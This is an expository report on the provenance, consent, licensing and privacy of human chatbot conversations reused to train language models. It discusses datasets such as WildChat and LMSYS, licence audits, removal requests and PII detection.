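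Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, compared the early LMSYS logs with six other collections, including a set of about 140,000 Arena votes from 2025. They found that 28.2% of the LMSYS conversations contained labels such as NAME_1, which LMSYS had substituted for people's names. Only 0.8% of conversations in the first WildChat release contained that dataset's redaction marks. The two teams probably used different rules, since Arena visitors are unlikely to have mentioned people 35 times as often. LMSYS's rule probably removed many names that needed no protection, because software has trouble distinguishing fictional characters from people the user knows.

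LMSYS reserved the right to tell anyone who downloaded its dataset of a million conversations to delete every copy. That right doesn't give the people who wrote the conversations a way to withdraw their own.

### WildChat's offer of free access

The WildChat team was more explicit than LMSYS about exchanging free access for conversations. It set up two public chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, and offered free use to anyone who let it collect and publish the conversations. At the time, GPT-4 cost $20 a month on OpenAI's site. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which hosts the project's website, says that users needed no account and gave no personal details to get access.

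A visitor first saw an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of data. It covered everything the visitor typed, all of the model's replies, and technical details such as the visitor's browser and IP address. The makers could use this data for research, to improve their service and to develop new products, including commercial ones. They could also publish it, pass it to third parties, and keep it for as long as they needed. After agreeing, the visitor had to confirm in a pop-up that read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

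The first full release contains 1,039,785 conversations held between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, about half of them in English. The makers used software to mask names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in several languages. They replaced each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that is the same each time the address appears, and kept an estimate of the user's country and region. They also published some browser information, and acknowledged that researchers might be able to use these details to link one person's conversations.

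In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied how individuals used WildChat to generate fiction. To group prompts by person, they looked for very similar prompts from different hashed addresses in the same area, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 people. They then charted the most prolific fiction user's prompts over time, and reprinted several versions of another user's time-travel story with the date and minute of each. None of this identifies anybody by name, but it shows that a hashed address works much like a pseudonym, under which a person's requests can accumulate for months.

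WildChat has grown to 4.7 million conversations, and Ai2 has changed the licence for the first release. Developers also train models on the collection. For example, Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, included 100,000 of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations among its instruction examples.

### Were WildChat's users informed?

The case that users consented is stronger here than for any other large chat log. Users had to agree twice, and the second notice was one short sentence about the outcome most likely to worry them. The makers released the data only after an internal review by Ai2's lawyers. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless wonder how many people read the agreement or understood what it implied. Nobody appears to have asked the users whether they did.

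The WildChat conversations don't clearly show whether users understood that they had agreed to publication. Gupta and colleagues classified 34% of the English conversations as requests for fiction and 10% as sexually explicit. Later researchers found personal details that the masking had missed, and WildChat's makers then took steps to remove them. People who typed intimate things after agreeing to publication may not have taken in the agreement, or they may equally have understood it and felt safe because nobody had asked for their name. Ai2 warns that the service's anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid if they had to register. If so, collecting no names protected users but also led them to disclose more.

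The agreement described the uses broadly as research and products and did not specifically mention training another chatbot, so even an attentive reader would have had trouble picturing them. Ai2 describes one model, WildLlama, that predicts the user's side of a conversation as well as the assistant's. According to Suh and Chang, researchers now use WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and similar collections to train "user models", which play the part of a person while developers train or test an assistant. These models learn to imitate the prompts that users wrote. A user who pictured academics reading old chats would have been right about some of the uses but would not have expected a model that simulates people like them.

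The agreement's broad wording raises Nissenbaum's transparency paradox. WildChat's users knowingly accepted publication if they read the pop-up, but their agreement to each particular use is weaker because it rests on a phrase that would cover nearly anything.

The service also required no account and had no way to determine a user's age, so a 13-year-old could click the same two buttons as an adult.

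### Were they free to refuse?

Nobody had to use WildChat, and visitors who refused lost nothing they already had. OpenAI offered a free version of ChatGPT on its own site in much of the world. People often exchange things of value without anyone calling the deal coercive, and WildChat described its deal more openly than most free services do.

Declining was harder for some people than for others because their alternatives were worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the free chatbots may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people who wanted to produce material that ordinary accounts discouraged. The makers traced about a quarter of users' IP addresses to Russia and mainland China, where OpenAI did not offer its service. This figure is approximate because people can disguise their location, but it is consistent with the suggestion. A student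 in Novosibirsk who declined might have had no easy access to GPT-4, whereas a software developer in Seattle could pay $20 for it.

The makers could have let people chat without agreeing to publication, which would have made consent freer. They had a reasonable objection, since they were paying for the models in order to build a public dataset, and a private option would have meant subsidising a chatbot for anyone who asked. The dataset also served a public purpose, because the companies that hold nearly all chat logs seldom let outsiders examine them. That purpose justifies the project better than it answers the worry about dependence, because people with no good alternative choose less freely however worthwhile the project is.

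### People mentioned in a chat

Suppose Ana had typed her question about her sister into WildChat instead of posting it on the family-advice forum. Her agreement would have covered all the data she provided, including her sister's story. But it could not have counted as her sister's consent, even if Ana had read both notices carefully.

To protect privacy, WildChat's makers used software to remove identifying details and cleaned the data again when other researchers found more, and they redact material when users ask. If a user tells a story about their sister, masking her name hides her from strangers but not from a relative who recognises the story. She also cannot easily ask for a redaction if she doesn't know that the conversation exists.

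Studies by researchers other than the dataset's makers also rely on the consent of the person typing. Gupta and colleagues did not seek approval from their university's ethics board, because the data was already public. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (*The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 2026) likewise concluded that their study needed no review, because they reasoned that WildChat's users had no reasonable expectation of privacy and that the researchers never dealt with them directly. Both teams still discuss possible harm to users. Deshmukh and colleagues also paraphrased every example they printed and did not try to identify anyone. But the argument about privacy expectations concerns the users who clicked to consent, and it does not obviously apply to a sister, a colleague or an ex-husband described by a user.

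### Leaving WildChat

Deshmukh and colleagues report that the newest version of WildChat omits some users who asked to be removed. There is no record of how many asked or how they proved that the conversations were theirs. This must be awkward without accounts, since users can't log in to delete their conversations and may now have different IP addresses. Ai2 links to a search tool for the dataset, where people could look for phrases they remember typing, although anyone else who knows those phrases can search for them too.

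A withdrawn conversation disappears from other people's datasets only if they plan for it, because text in a separate copy stays there until somebody updates the copy. Deshmukh and colleagues gathered 275,635 story prompts from WildChat but decided to release only their own labels and the conversation identifiers. Anyone who wants the text must fetch it from the official dataset, which omits withdrawn conversations. A few months earlier, Gupta and colleagues, who share two members with that team, had announced that they were releasing the fiction conversations they found.

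Few other dataset makers have recorded that they removed people on request at all, though releasing identifiers instead of text costs researchers little.

### How a complaint becomes a preference pair

The WildChat project collected users' conversations with a chatbot without asking them to compare responses. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Microsoft, introduced a method for extracting preferences from those conversations. The method relies on people saying what they think of a response in their next message, by thanking the chatbot or telling it to try again.

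In an invented example, a user asks for a note to a landlord about a broken heater. The chatbot writes five paragraphs. The user replies, "Too long, just two sentences." Shi and colleagues would process this exchange as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads each of the user's messages and checks it against nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Here it finds a request for revision.
2. GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to want, in this case a very short note.
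3. The researchers take the conversation up to the long letter as the prompt and label the letter as the worse response.
4. GPT-4 writes a new response to the same prompt, with the summary as guidance and an instruction to be safe. This becomes the better response.

Researchers used GPT-4 to detect user satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations of more than one exchange. It detected dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. The resulting dataset has 20,281 preference pairs. In a second version, smaller models generated both responses in each pair, and the researchers discarded any pair in which the supposedly better response did not fit the user's wishes. They report that models trained on the data matched users' preferences significantly better.

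The labels are less certain than votes in the Arena. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which mattered more. Shi and colleagues say people agreed with one another about as well. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 judged that a little over 70% of its new responses suited the user's wishes better than the responses they replaced. The users never saw the new responses, so they never confirmed that these were better.

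This method makes consent harder to describe. The user in the example wrote a prompt and, without intending to, also judged a response. WildChat's agreement is broad enough to cover both. But if a company applied the method to its own chat logs, an instruction such as "shorter, please" could become training data even though the user had never pressed the thumbs-up button. One of the nine signs of satisfaction is that the user shares personal details. This is a sensible thing to measure, since people do confide in assistants they find helpful, but it means that the more private parts of a conversation can help mark a response as good.

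### Paid writers, employees and volunteers

Other dataset makers recruited people specifically to write or judge text for an AI system. What these contributors agreed to is a useful standard of comparison for text that people wrote for unrelated reasons.

| Dataset | Size | Collected | Contributors | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 169,000 preference pairs | by 2022 | crowdworkers | pay |
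| Dolly | 15,011 prompts with answers | March and April 2023 | Databricks employees | prizes for the top 20 |
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | by April 2023 | more than 13,500 volunteers | no pay |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | November and December 2023 | recruited study participants | £9 an hour |

Anthropic built HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") with crowdworkers from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who talked to a model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpful part, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the better response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which Anthropic then treated as the worse one. The workers knew their job involved an AI. Anthropic's paper doesn't describe a way for them to withdraw a conversation later, and people don't usually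 expect one in this kind of paid work.

Databricks, a software company, wanted an instruction dataset that businesses could use freely, without text from OpenAI's models. It held a contest to encourage its employees to write prompts and answers in categories such as brainstorming and summarising. The rules barred them from using generative AI, or any website except Wikipedia. The company says that, to its knowledge, the dataset contains no private individual's identifying details. This is plausible, because most of the employees were inventing tasks and had no reason to write about their own troubles. They knew the purpose and audience from the start. It is less clear how free they felt to ignore their employer's contest, though with thousands of colleagues and 15,011 examples, most could have stayed out without anyone noticing.

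OpenAssistant's unpaid volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's, in 35 languages, and added over 460,000 ratings. They could flag messages containing personal information. They joined because they wanted an open chatbot to exist, and they wrote their text to be published for that purpose. Of all alignment training sets, this one probably comes closest to using people's text as they wanted. However, Shi and colleagues observe that people wrote both sides of these conversations, which makes them a poorer guide to how people use a real chatbot. The volunteers were also an unusual group, and about nine in ten of the 226 who answered a survey were men.

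### PRISM's consent form

PRISM began as a study, led by researchers at Oxford, of whose preferences shape language models, and it treated contributors as research participants. The study recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. They gave informed consent and answered questions about themselves and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Then 1,396 of them talked to models drawn from a set of 21, scored the responses and explained what they liked. A university ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand.

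Unlike nearly every other dataset, this one records who was speaking. A developer can check whether older people or people from a particular region prefer different responses, and can see which groups are missing. Neither is possible with ShareGPT or Reddit votes. To allow this, the researchers had to collect more personal information. They replaced participants' identities with codes and screened the text for identifying details, but an entry that gives someone's age, religion, birthplace and occupation alongside their opinions on abortion is still more revealing than an anonymous prompt. Informed consent matters more in a study like this because participants are agreeing to share more about themselves.

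PRISM is much smaller than chat-log datasets such as WildChat, whose first release has more than 100 times as many conversations. Suh and Chang left PRISM out of their comparison because they needed 50,000 conversations from each source. A large company could pay and properly inform a million people, but most universities could not.

The datasets differ in more than size. Suh and Chang trained a program to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for random guessing, and it recognised HH-RLHF's paid conversations 86% of the time. The datasets also differ in their dates, models and topics, so the result does not isolate the effect of payment or consent. Pairs of the unpaid datasets remained easy to tell apart even when the researchers matched them by topic, task and length. Crowdworkers following instructions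 apparently write differently from people who want something from a chatbot, and a developer who replaces one group's text with the other's will train a model on different requests.

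## Audits of licences and of copying between datasets

A developer who finds a forum or chat dataset online usually decides whether to use it by its licence, which is often just a label on the download page. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, audited 1,858 datasets in 44 alignment collections to check how far developers could trust those labels. A version of the audit later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024).

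### How the auditors traced a licence

Mahari and colleagues gathered every statement about each dataset's licence from its paper and from the websites GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data itself. They excluded licences for the accompanying code, and counted a Hugging Face label only if the makers had uploaded it.

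The auditors then sorted the licences by their conditions. Some limit a dataset to non-commercial or academic use, some require credit, and some require anyone who adapts the data to release the result on the same terms (share-alike). If a dataset had several licences, the auditors applied the strictest.

Suppose a university team keeps its dataset and the code that built it in one GitHub repository. The repository has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but the team's paper limits the data to academic research. Somebody re-uploads the data to Hugging Face and selects "MIT" as the licence. The auditors would class this dataset as academic-only and Hugging Face's label as too permissive. They suspect that many of the errors they found arose because people confused the code's licence with the data's in this way.

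Each of the three sites showed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. After reading the papers and project pages, the auditors still found no licence for 31%. They argue that developers can often treat these datasets as open to commercial use, since the makers set no conditions, but say this depends on the country and on how much risk a developer will accept. This reading is generous, because copyright normally reserves an author's rights unless the author gives them up. The makers' silence is therefore weak evidence that they gave permission, and no evidence that the original writers did.

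### Why the published error rates differ

The audit's abstract gives an error rate of "50%+", but its introduction puts the figure at 66%. The detailed results suggest that the two numbers describe different sites:

| Share of the 1,858 datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence shown | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Category differs from the auditors' | 57% | 65% | 46% |
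| Site's category too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The introduction's figure of 66% covers only Hugging Face, for which the detailed results give 65%. The abstract's "50%+" fits the average across the three sites, which is 56%.

Both figures count a blank as an error if the auditors found a licence elsewhere, and blanks account for about three quarters of the disagreements on Hugging Face. A wrong label is more misleading than a blank, because a developer who sees a blank knows to look further. Wrong labels were also common by the auditors' counts. Hugging Face showed a licence for 569 of the datasets, and 309 of these (54%) were in a different category from the one the auditors assigned, nearly always a more permissive one. The makers of 432 datasets had restricted them to non-commercial or academic use, and Hugging Face showed 122 of those as open to commercial use.

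*The Data Provenance Project* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and smaller check by some of the same people, sampled 84 datasets on Hugging Face and found 49% mislabelled, again usually as more permissive than they were.

### How repackaging loosens a licence

Most of the licences in the audit required credit, and about a third had a share-alike clause. Both conditions are hard to meet when people merge datasets. Someone who combines 200 datasets must credit 200 teams, but often cites only the collection they downloaded. Share-alike clauses can also conflict, because two different licences may each require the merged dataset to be released under that licence's terms. Mahari and colleagues found that people who repackage data frequently replace the original licences with a new one, which is sometimes looser.

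The terms can loosen again when somebody trains a model. The auditors cite WizardCoder, a programming model that its developers licensed for commercial use. They had trained it on text from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms did not allow for that purpose.

Developers also have a motive to overlook restrictions, because the non-commercial and academic datasets contain material that a company building a general assistant would want. These datasets covered an average of 3.4 kinds of task each, compared with 1.7 for the commercial ones, and they were richer in creative writing, brainstorming and explanation.

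More recent evidence suggests that people neglect even the easiest licence conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT require users to do little more than keep the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of Hugging Face and GitHub, found that 96.5% of datasets lacked the required licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and the copyright notice. Of the models built on datasets with proper notices, 27.59% preserved them. This audit's test was stricter than the 2023 audit's, since a dataset can have the right label and still lack the text, so the two audits' figures don't show whether labelling has improved.

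### Licensing other people's words

People can pass on only the rights they hold. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that the 2023 auditors use as an example, combines passages from 536 Wikipedia articles with more than 100,000 questions written by paid workers. Its makers can license the questions, but the passages stay under Wikipedia's share-alike terms regardless of the label on the dataset. In *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, the Hugging Face user hac541309 raised the same problem over a very large collection for general training, asking Ai2 how it could redistribute Wikipedia under its own licence.

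WildChat's makers have a better claim than most, because their users agreed to let them publish and share the conversations. That agreement covers only what the users had a right to give. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that much of the later traffic in a newer public version of WildChat consisted of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translating a text or picking out the names in it. These prompts look automated, and other people may well have written the texts inside them. If so, those people never saw WildChat's agreement.

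Ai2 originally released WildChat under its ImpACT licences, which it designed to set a user's rights according to the risks of a particular dataset or model and to leave room to address unforeseen harms. It later moved WildChat to ODC-By, a standard open licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a dataset if they credit it. ODC-By covers rights in the database as a whole, but its text excludes other rights in the individual items, such as privacy and data protection rights.

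The people who typed the conversations had no part in this change. They had agreed to let the makers publish the data, but that agreement did not set the terms for whoever received it. The earlier terms may still apply to some older copies. When Ai2 made the same switch for Dolma, its dataset for general training, it told people who already had Dolma that they could use their existing copies under ODC-By, and that anyone who had built something from it could keep the ImpACT licence on their own version. If the same applies to WildChat, identical conversations are now circulating under at least two sets of terms.

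### From a shared link to a 2026 model

UltraFeedback, a preference dataset from 2023, combines text from many sources under a single licence label. According to its project page, *UltraFeedback* (2024), it contains about 64,000 prompts from six sources, including ShareGPT. Another source, FLAN, is itself a collection that the 2023 auditors broke down into 450 datasets. Each prompt has four responses from various models, rated by GPT-4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists the finished dataset's licence as MIT.

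NVIDIA wanted preference data that businesses could use with fewer doubts about the terms. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn that OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use of UltraFeedback because GPT-4 supplied its ratings. Their own dataset has 40,476 samples. The 16,920 samples that cover programming or are in languages other than English take their prompts from ShareGPT, and the other 23,556 take theirs from WildChat.

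In an invented example, a student asks ChatGPT in March 2023 why a Python script keeps crashing, and uses ShareGPT to send the conversation to a friend. Somebody scrapes it, and the prompt reaches NVIDIA in a copy with the label CC0, which is a waiver of all rights. NVIDIA then does the following:

1. It removes ChatGPT's side of the conversation and has other models write new replies to the student's messages.
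2. Two models each respond to the student's last message.
3. Three to five paid annotators compare the responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and explain their choice in a sentence or two.
4. The team keeps the three judgements that agree most, and drops the sample if even those are far apart.
5. It publishes the result under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit.

NVIDIA used this data in the preference training of Nemotron 3 Nano, which it released in December 2025 and described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model and reports that its developers used the same data for preference training. Both models could therefore have been tuned on a question that someone wrote in 2023 and meant for one friend.

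NVIDIA was careful about rights. It replaced ChatGPT's words even where they were only background to the response being judged, and it contracted with the French company Mistral for permission to publish the output of two of its models. It also filtered out samples containing identifying information. But it relied on the CC0 label for the ShareGPT prompts, which students and others had written. Only someone who holds rights in a text can waive them, and a person who scraped ShareGPT held none in what its users had typed. Two years earlier, Longpre and colleagues had cited ShareGPT as an example of an ambiguously licensed dataset.

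WildChat reached Ai2's own models more directly. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built the instruction data for Tülu 3 partly from WildChat, and Ai2 then adapted that data for its OLMo 2 models. In the training data for Olmo 3, released in late 2025, WildChat supplied 302,406 of about 2.1 million instruction examples and 30,248 of roughly 150,000 preference pairs. These counts come from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose researchers trained their own models on the same mixture.

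Ai2 documents its data far more fully than most developers do, but its provenance records still have gaps. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a benchmark for detecting whether a model has trained on a given text. To build it, the researchers needed similar texts that Ai2's OLMo 2 had not seen. For one group of reused prompts, they could not tell whether any such texts remained, because many datasets had been merged into that group without a record of which prompt came from which dataset.

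### What a correct licence leaves out

An auditor using the 2023 method would mark the licence of HelpSteer3-Preference as correct, because the paper and the download page, both from the dataset's makers, give the same one. This check would not reveal that the student with the crashing script was never asked for consent.

Mahari and colleagues collected the licences that makers report for their own datasets, and assumed that the makers held some copyright in those datasets. They acknowledge that they did not investigate whether the makers had permission to use the text in the first place. A developer can use this kind of audit to learn what a dataset's makers want, which is useful to a company worried about being sued by them. To learn what the writers wanted, a developer would need the notice or agreement that the writers saw, which licence labels do not record.

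A dataset could also consist entirely of text from willing volunteers and have no licence only because they forgot to fill in a form. The 2023 auditors would have listed it as "unspecified", along with scraped posts whose writers didn't know their text was being used.

Private collections are even harder to check. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations*, counted 725,219 stored chatbot conversations that a company might use to build a sales assistant. He proposes a register of where each conversation came from and what its source permits, but he did not inspect such a register in his audit and does not claim that all the conversations are cleared for training. Many audits would be easier to interpret if they included an equally plain account of what was not checked.

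### Model-written data with human seeds

Developers increasingly have models write their training data, but the data often still includes some of the original writers' text. For Nemotron 3 Nano's general chat data, NVIDIA took prompts from WildChat and the LMSYS chat logs, had newer models answer them, and then had the same models play the user and continue the conversation. In a long conversation, the opening prompt may be the only text a person wrote, but it sets the subject of the rest.

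*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers added more WildChat prompts to their instruction data and replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. WildChat's users had shared their conversations in exchange for free access to those two older models. Their prompts remain in use even though the models' original answers are now out of date.

The human text that seeds a dataset can also be much harder to recognise than a prompt. To teach Nemotron 3 Nano to write formal proofs, NVIDIA started with 580,000 theorems from online mathematics communities, including two Stack Exchange sites. One model translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and another tried to prove them. Filtering left 300,000 examples. Stack Exchange's requirement to credit the writer may not apply here, since copyright protects the writer's wording but not the mathematical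 fact. The requirement would be difficult to honour in any case, because the translation need not keep any of the original wording.

When a dataset includes a model's output, the terms of the company that runs the model also matter, such as OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competitors. About 12% of the datasets in the 2023 audit had annotations from OpenAI's models, and the auditors were unsure how far the ban reached. A university that publishes GPT-4's answers isn't competing with OpenAI, but OpenAI might still sue it for breach of contract because it can foresee that somebody will use the answers to compete. It is similarly unclear whether the ban covers Ai2's use of GPT-4.1 for Olmo 3, since people may disagree about whether a non-profit's freely available model competes with OpenAI's.

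The auditors found that non-commercial or academic-only licences covered 61% of datasets from 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. But they classed OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, and 2023 was when developers began using ChatGPT to produce large amounts of training data. Part of the apparent rise therefore reflects one company's rules about its own output, and is weak evidence that dataset makers themselves became more restrictive.

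By 2025, developers could avoid the problem by using models that anyone may download and run. NVIDIA generated its chat data with such models from OpenAI and Alibaba. This resolves the question of permission from the companies that made the models, but it does not address whether the people who wrote the WildChat prompts consented to this use.

### After a removal request

Suppose Ana typed the question about her sister into WildChat in 2023 and now asks Ai2 to remove it. She might well succeed, since WildChat's newest version omits data from some users who made such requests. No published study appears to trace a removal from WildChat through the datasets built on it, but the dates and descriptions of those datasets show how much would have to be done to remove her question from them too.

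The University of Massachusetts keeps a copy of WildChat on its computing cluster for researchers. According to the university's *Wildchat* page, staff downloaded it in July 2024 from an account that had repackaged the data, not from Ai2. If Ai2 removed text from WildChat, the removal would reach this copy only if the account's owner updated the repackaged version and the university downloaded it again, or if someone at the university noticed Ai2's change and applied it. The page cites the original WildChat paper, so researchers who use the copy may reasonably believe they have the official data.

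Ana's question could also be in WildChat-50M, for which a group at New York University had more than 50 models answer WildChat's prompts. Hugging Face lists each model's results as a separate dataset. The datasets all date from December 2024, and several have about 990,000 rows. If her prompt is in one of them, it is probably in many.

It would be hard to find and delete every copy of a user's prompt, because developers alter prompts when they reuse them. In OLMo 2's preference data, 10,794 WildChat prompts have an added instruction, such as a word limit, so a search for exact matches would miss them. NVIDIA had a model translate existing English training data into French, Spanish, Italian, German and Japanese, so a copy could also be in a language the user can't read.

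These people would not necessarily be breaking a rule by keeping the text. ODC-By requires them to credit WildChat but not to check for updates. A deletion takes effect only where somebody carries it out, unlike Ai2's new terms for Dolma, which applied automatically to copies people already had.

People may even restore text that is missing from a released dataset. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that used one of NVIDIA's released training sets, which lacked the mathematics prompts. The researchers restored 22,056 of them from the original datasets. These competition problems probably contained nothing private, and a complete dataset makes for a better experiment. But a researcher with an older copy of a chat dataset could just as easily restore missing text without knowing that someone had asked for its removal.

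Removing text from models that have already trained on it is harder still. Featherless AI's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT no wildchat data* page offers a version of Tülu 3 whose developers left WildChat out of its instruction training, which meant training a separate model. Developers will do that to measure what a large source contributes, but they are unlikely to do it to remove one person's question about her sister.

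## How much personal information the datasets hold and whether models repeat it

If Ana's question about her sister stays in WildChat, anyone who downloads the dataset can read it. A model trained on it might repeat it to a stranger. Someone could also use a model to infer facts about Ana that she never typed, such as her age or country. The evidence for each of these harms is different, though people often call them all "leaks". Researchers have found real people's details in WildChat and have inferred real users' traits from their chats. They have also tested whether alignment training makes models repeat details about a named person, but the most direct test used invented people.

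### What people typed into WildChat

The best-known measurement comes from *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024). They sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking only one per hashed IP address so that a few heavy users could not dominate. A commercial Microsoft detector flagged personally identifiable information (PII) in over 70% of users' queries. WildChat's makers had already masked PII with Presidio, a free rule-based tool that often misses details in an unusual format.

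The 70% figure overstates how often people revealed someone's identity. Most of the flags were names of people and organisations. An organisation's name may identify nobody, and many of the people were probably fictional, since names were most common in stories and role play. If a user asks for a story about a man called James who lives upstairs, neither software nor a human reader can tell whether James exists. The detector also misread computer code, for example labelling "object.id" as a web address. None of the strings it flagged as international bank account numbers was correct, and most were access tokens for online services, which are private because a stranger could use them.

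The rarer flags are better evidence of real personal information. Mireshghallah and colleagues checked the email, street and IP addresses by hand and found that almost all the labels were correct and that many of the details belonged to real people. They discarded the passport category because of its errors, but it contained a genuine passport number. So WildChat still exposed real people after its makers had cleaned it. The share of conversations that did this is unknown, but it was probably well below 70%.

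The team was surprised to find identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. The translation figure is still below the overall rate, so by this count translation is not an especially risky task. The details probably appear because people who want a letter translated or improved paste in the whole letter, which is often about somebody else. One prompt contained a professor's recommendation letter with the student's marks, and another quoted a business negotiation and named the other party. Neither the student nor the negotiator had agreed to publication, although WildChat's users had.

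Personal information also includes private facts that a detector of names and numbers would miss. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same conversations by topic, and almost 15% touched on something sensitive that falls outside PII, such as drug use or sexual preferences. They checked 20 flagged conversations per topic and found that GPT-4 was right 87% of the time on average, but this check doesn't measure how many sensitive conversations it missed. The list of topics was also broad. It included schoolwork and television fandoms as well as health and erotic writing, so not every conversation on these topics would embarrass its writer.

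Nor are these rates typical of chatbots in general. The sample was in English only, and WildChat's anonymity may have attracted unusually private requests.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, avoided that problem by paying people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their own ChatGPT histories. They used a model to label 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. This figure is lower than 70% partly because it counts single messages, and it uses a different definition of personal information, so the two figures don't show a change over time.

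About a quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, 19% concerned habits and lifestyle, and 12% concerned mood or personality. Personal identifiers and account credentials made up about 2% each. Removing every name, number and password from these histories would therefore leave most of the personal information in place.

### What detectors catch and miss

Tools for detecting personal information have improved since WildChat's makers first used Presidio. In August 2026 OpenAI published the documentation for Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. The model is designed to detect eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that it may miss uncommon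 names, initials and regional naming customs, that it may do worse outside English, and that it sometimes masks public figures or ordinary nouns. They also say that it does not guarantee anonymity.

Suppose Ana had written, "Leila stopped her antidepressants after the baby came, and Tom doesn't know." A filter of this kind would aim to mask "Leila" and "Tom". It would leave the mentions of the antidepressants, the baby and the secret, because these are not identifiers. De Bourcy and colleagues designed the filter to preserve context that isn't closely tied to a person, which makes sense for a developer who wants usable text.

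The best detectors now do well at finding identifiers with a regular format. Hsu and Berlin (2026) compared four detectors, including their own, in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. They used 100,000 WildChat conversations to set each detector's sensitivity so that, for any type of identifier, it raised a false alarm in at most one conversation in a thousand. They then tested the detectors on two artificial collections of text. On one collection, Privacy Filter found 99% of email addresses and 95% of phone numbers. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 98% of credit card numbers, while the two others that covered this type found 69% and 57%.

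Hsu and Berlin's detector found between 97% and 100% of a mixed group of card, tax and social security numbers in six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. It covers only 12 types of structured identifier, which do not include names, street addresses or life stories.

The score of Hsu and Berlin's detector depended heavily on what counted as a correct answer. One collection labelled the string in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the text to require some supporting context. With exactly the same output, their detector found 92% of social security numbers under the new labels and 24% under the old ones. A claim that "99% of PII" was removed from a dataset is therefore hard to interpret unless its makers also say what they counted as PII.

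Names are harder to detect, because many are also ordinary words. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models regularly miss people's names in ambiguous contexts, even in short passages.

Hashing a user's IP address doesn't change the conversation, so an email address typed into a prompt stays there. Some researchers who use these datasets still assume that the problem is solved. *PromptPrint* (2026) states that WildChat retains no identifying information because its makers hashed all user identities. This is especially odd because the paper's experiment tests whether people can be recognised by how they write their prompts.

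### Guessing what people left out

Even a perfect detector would remove only the personal details stated in the text. Zaman and Garimella tested how much a model could infer from what remains. For 1,057 of their donors, they removed messages in which people openly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to guess three facts about each person from the remaining messages. The scores below balance wrong guesses against missed ones, and 1 is perfect.

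| Fact | Model's score | Score for always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Easy clues probably raised the score for country. Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, and place names seem to have stayed in the text. The introduction describes removing them, but the methods section describes that step only for a separate count. Current models are much stronger than Llama 3.3 and would presumably do better.

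The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that users who asked technical questions were male and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It correctly identified only half of the women, about half of the Pakistanis, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A woman in Lahore who writes software might therefore keep her real identity private but be assigned a false one, which could matter if a company used such guesses to choose her advertisements.

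For gender and country, the model typically inferred the right answer within the first 5% of a person's history. Public datasets usually contain less text per person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed the most suspicious traffic from the newest WildChat release and analysed the remaining 2.5 million conversations, which came from 1.8 million hashed addresses. That is about 1.4 conversations per address, although one person may have used several addresses. A company that holds months of someone's chats is much better placed to profile them than a stranger with a copy of WildChat.

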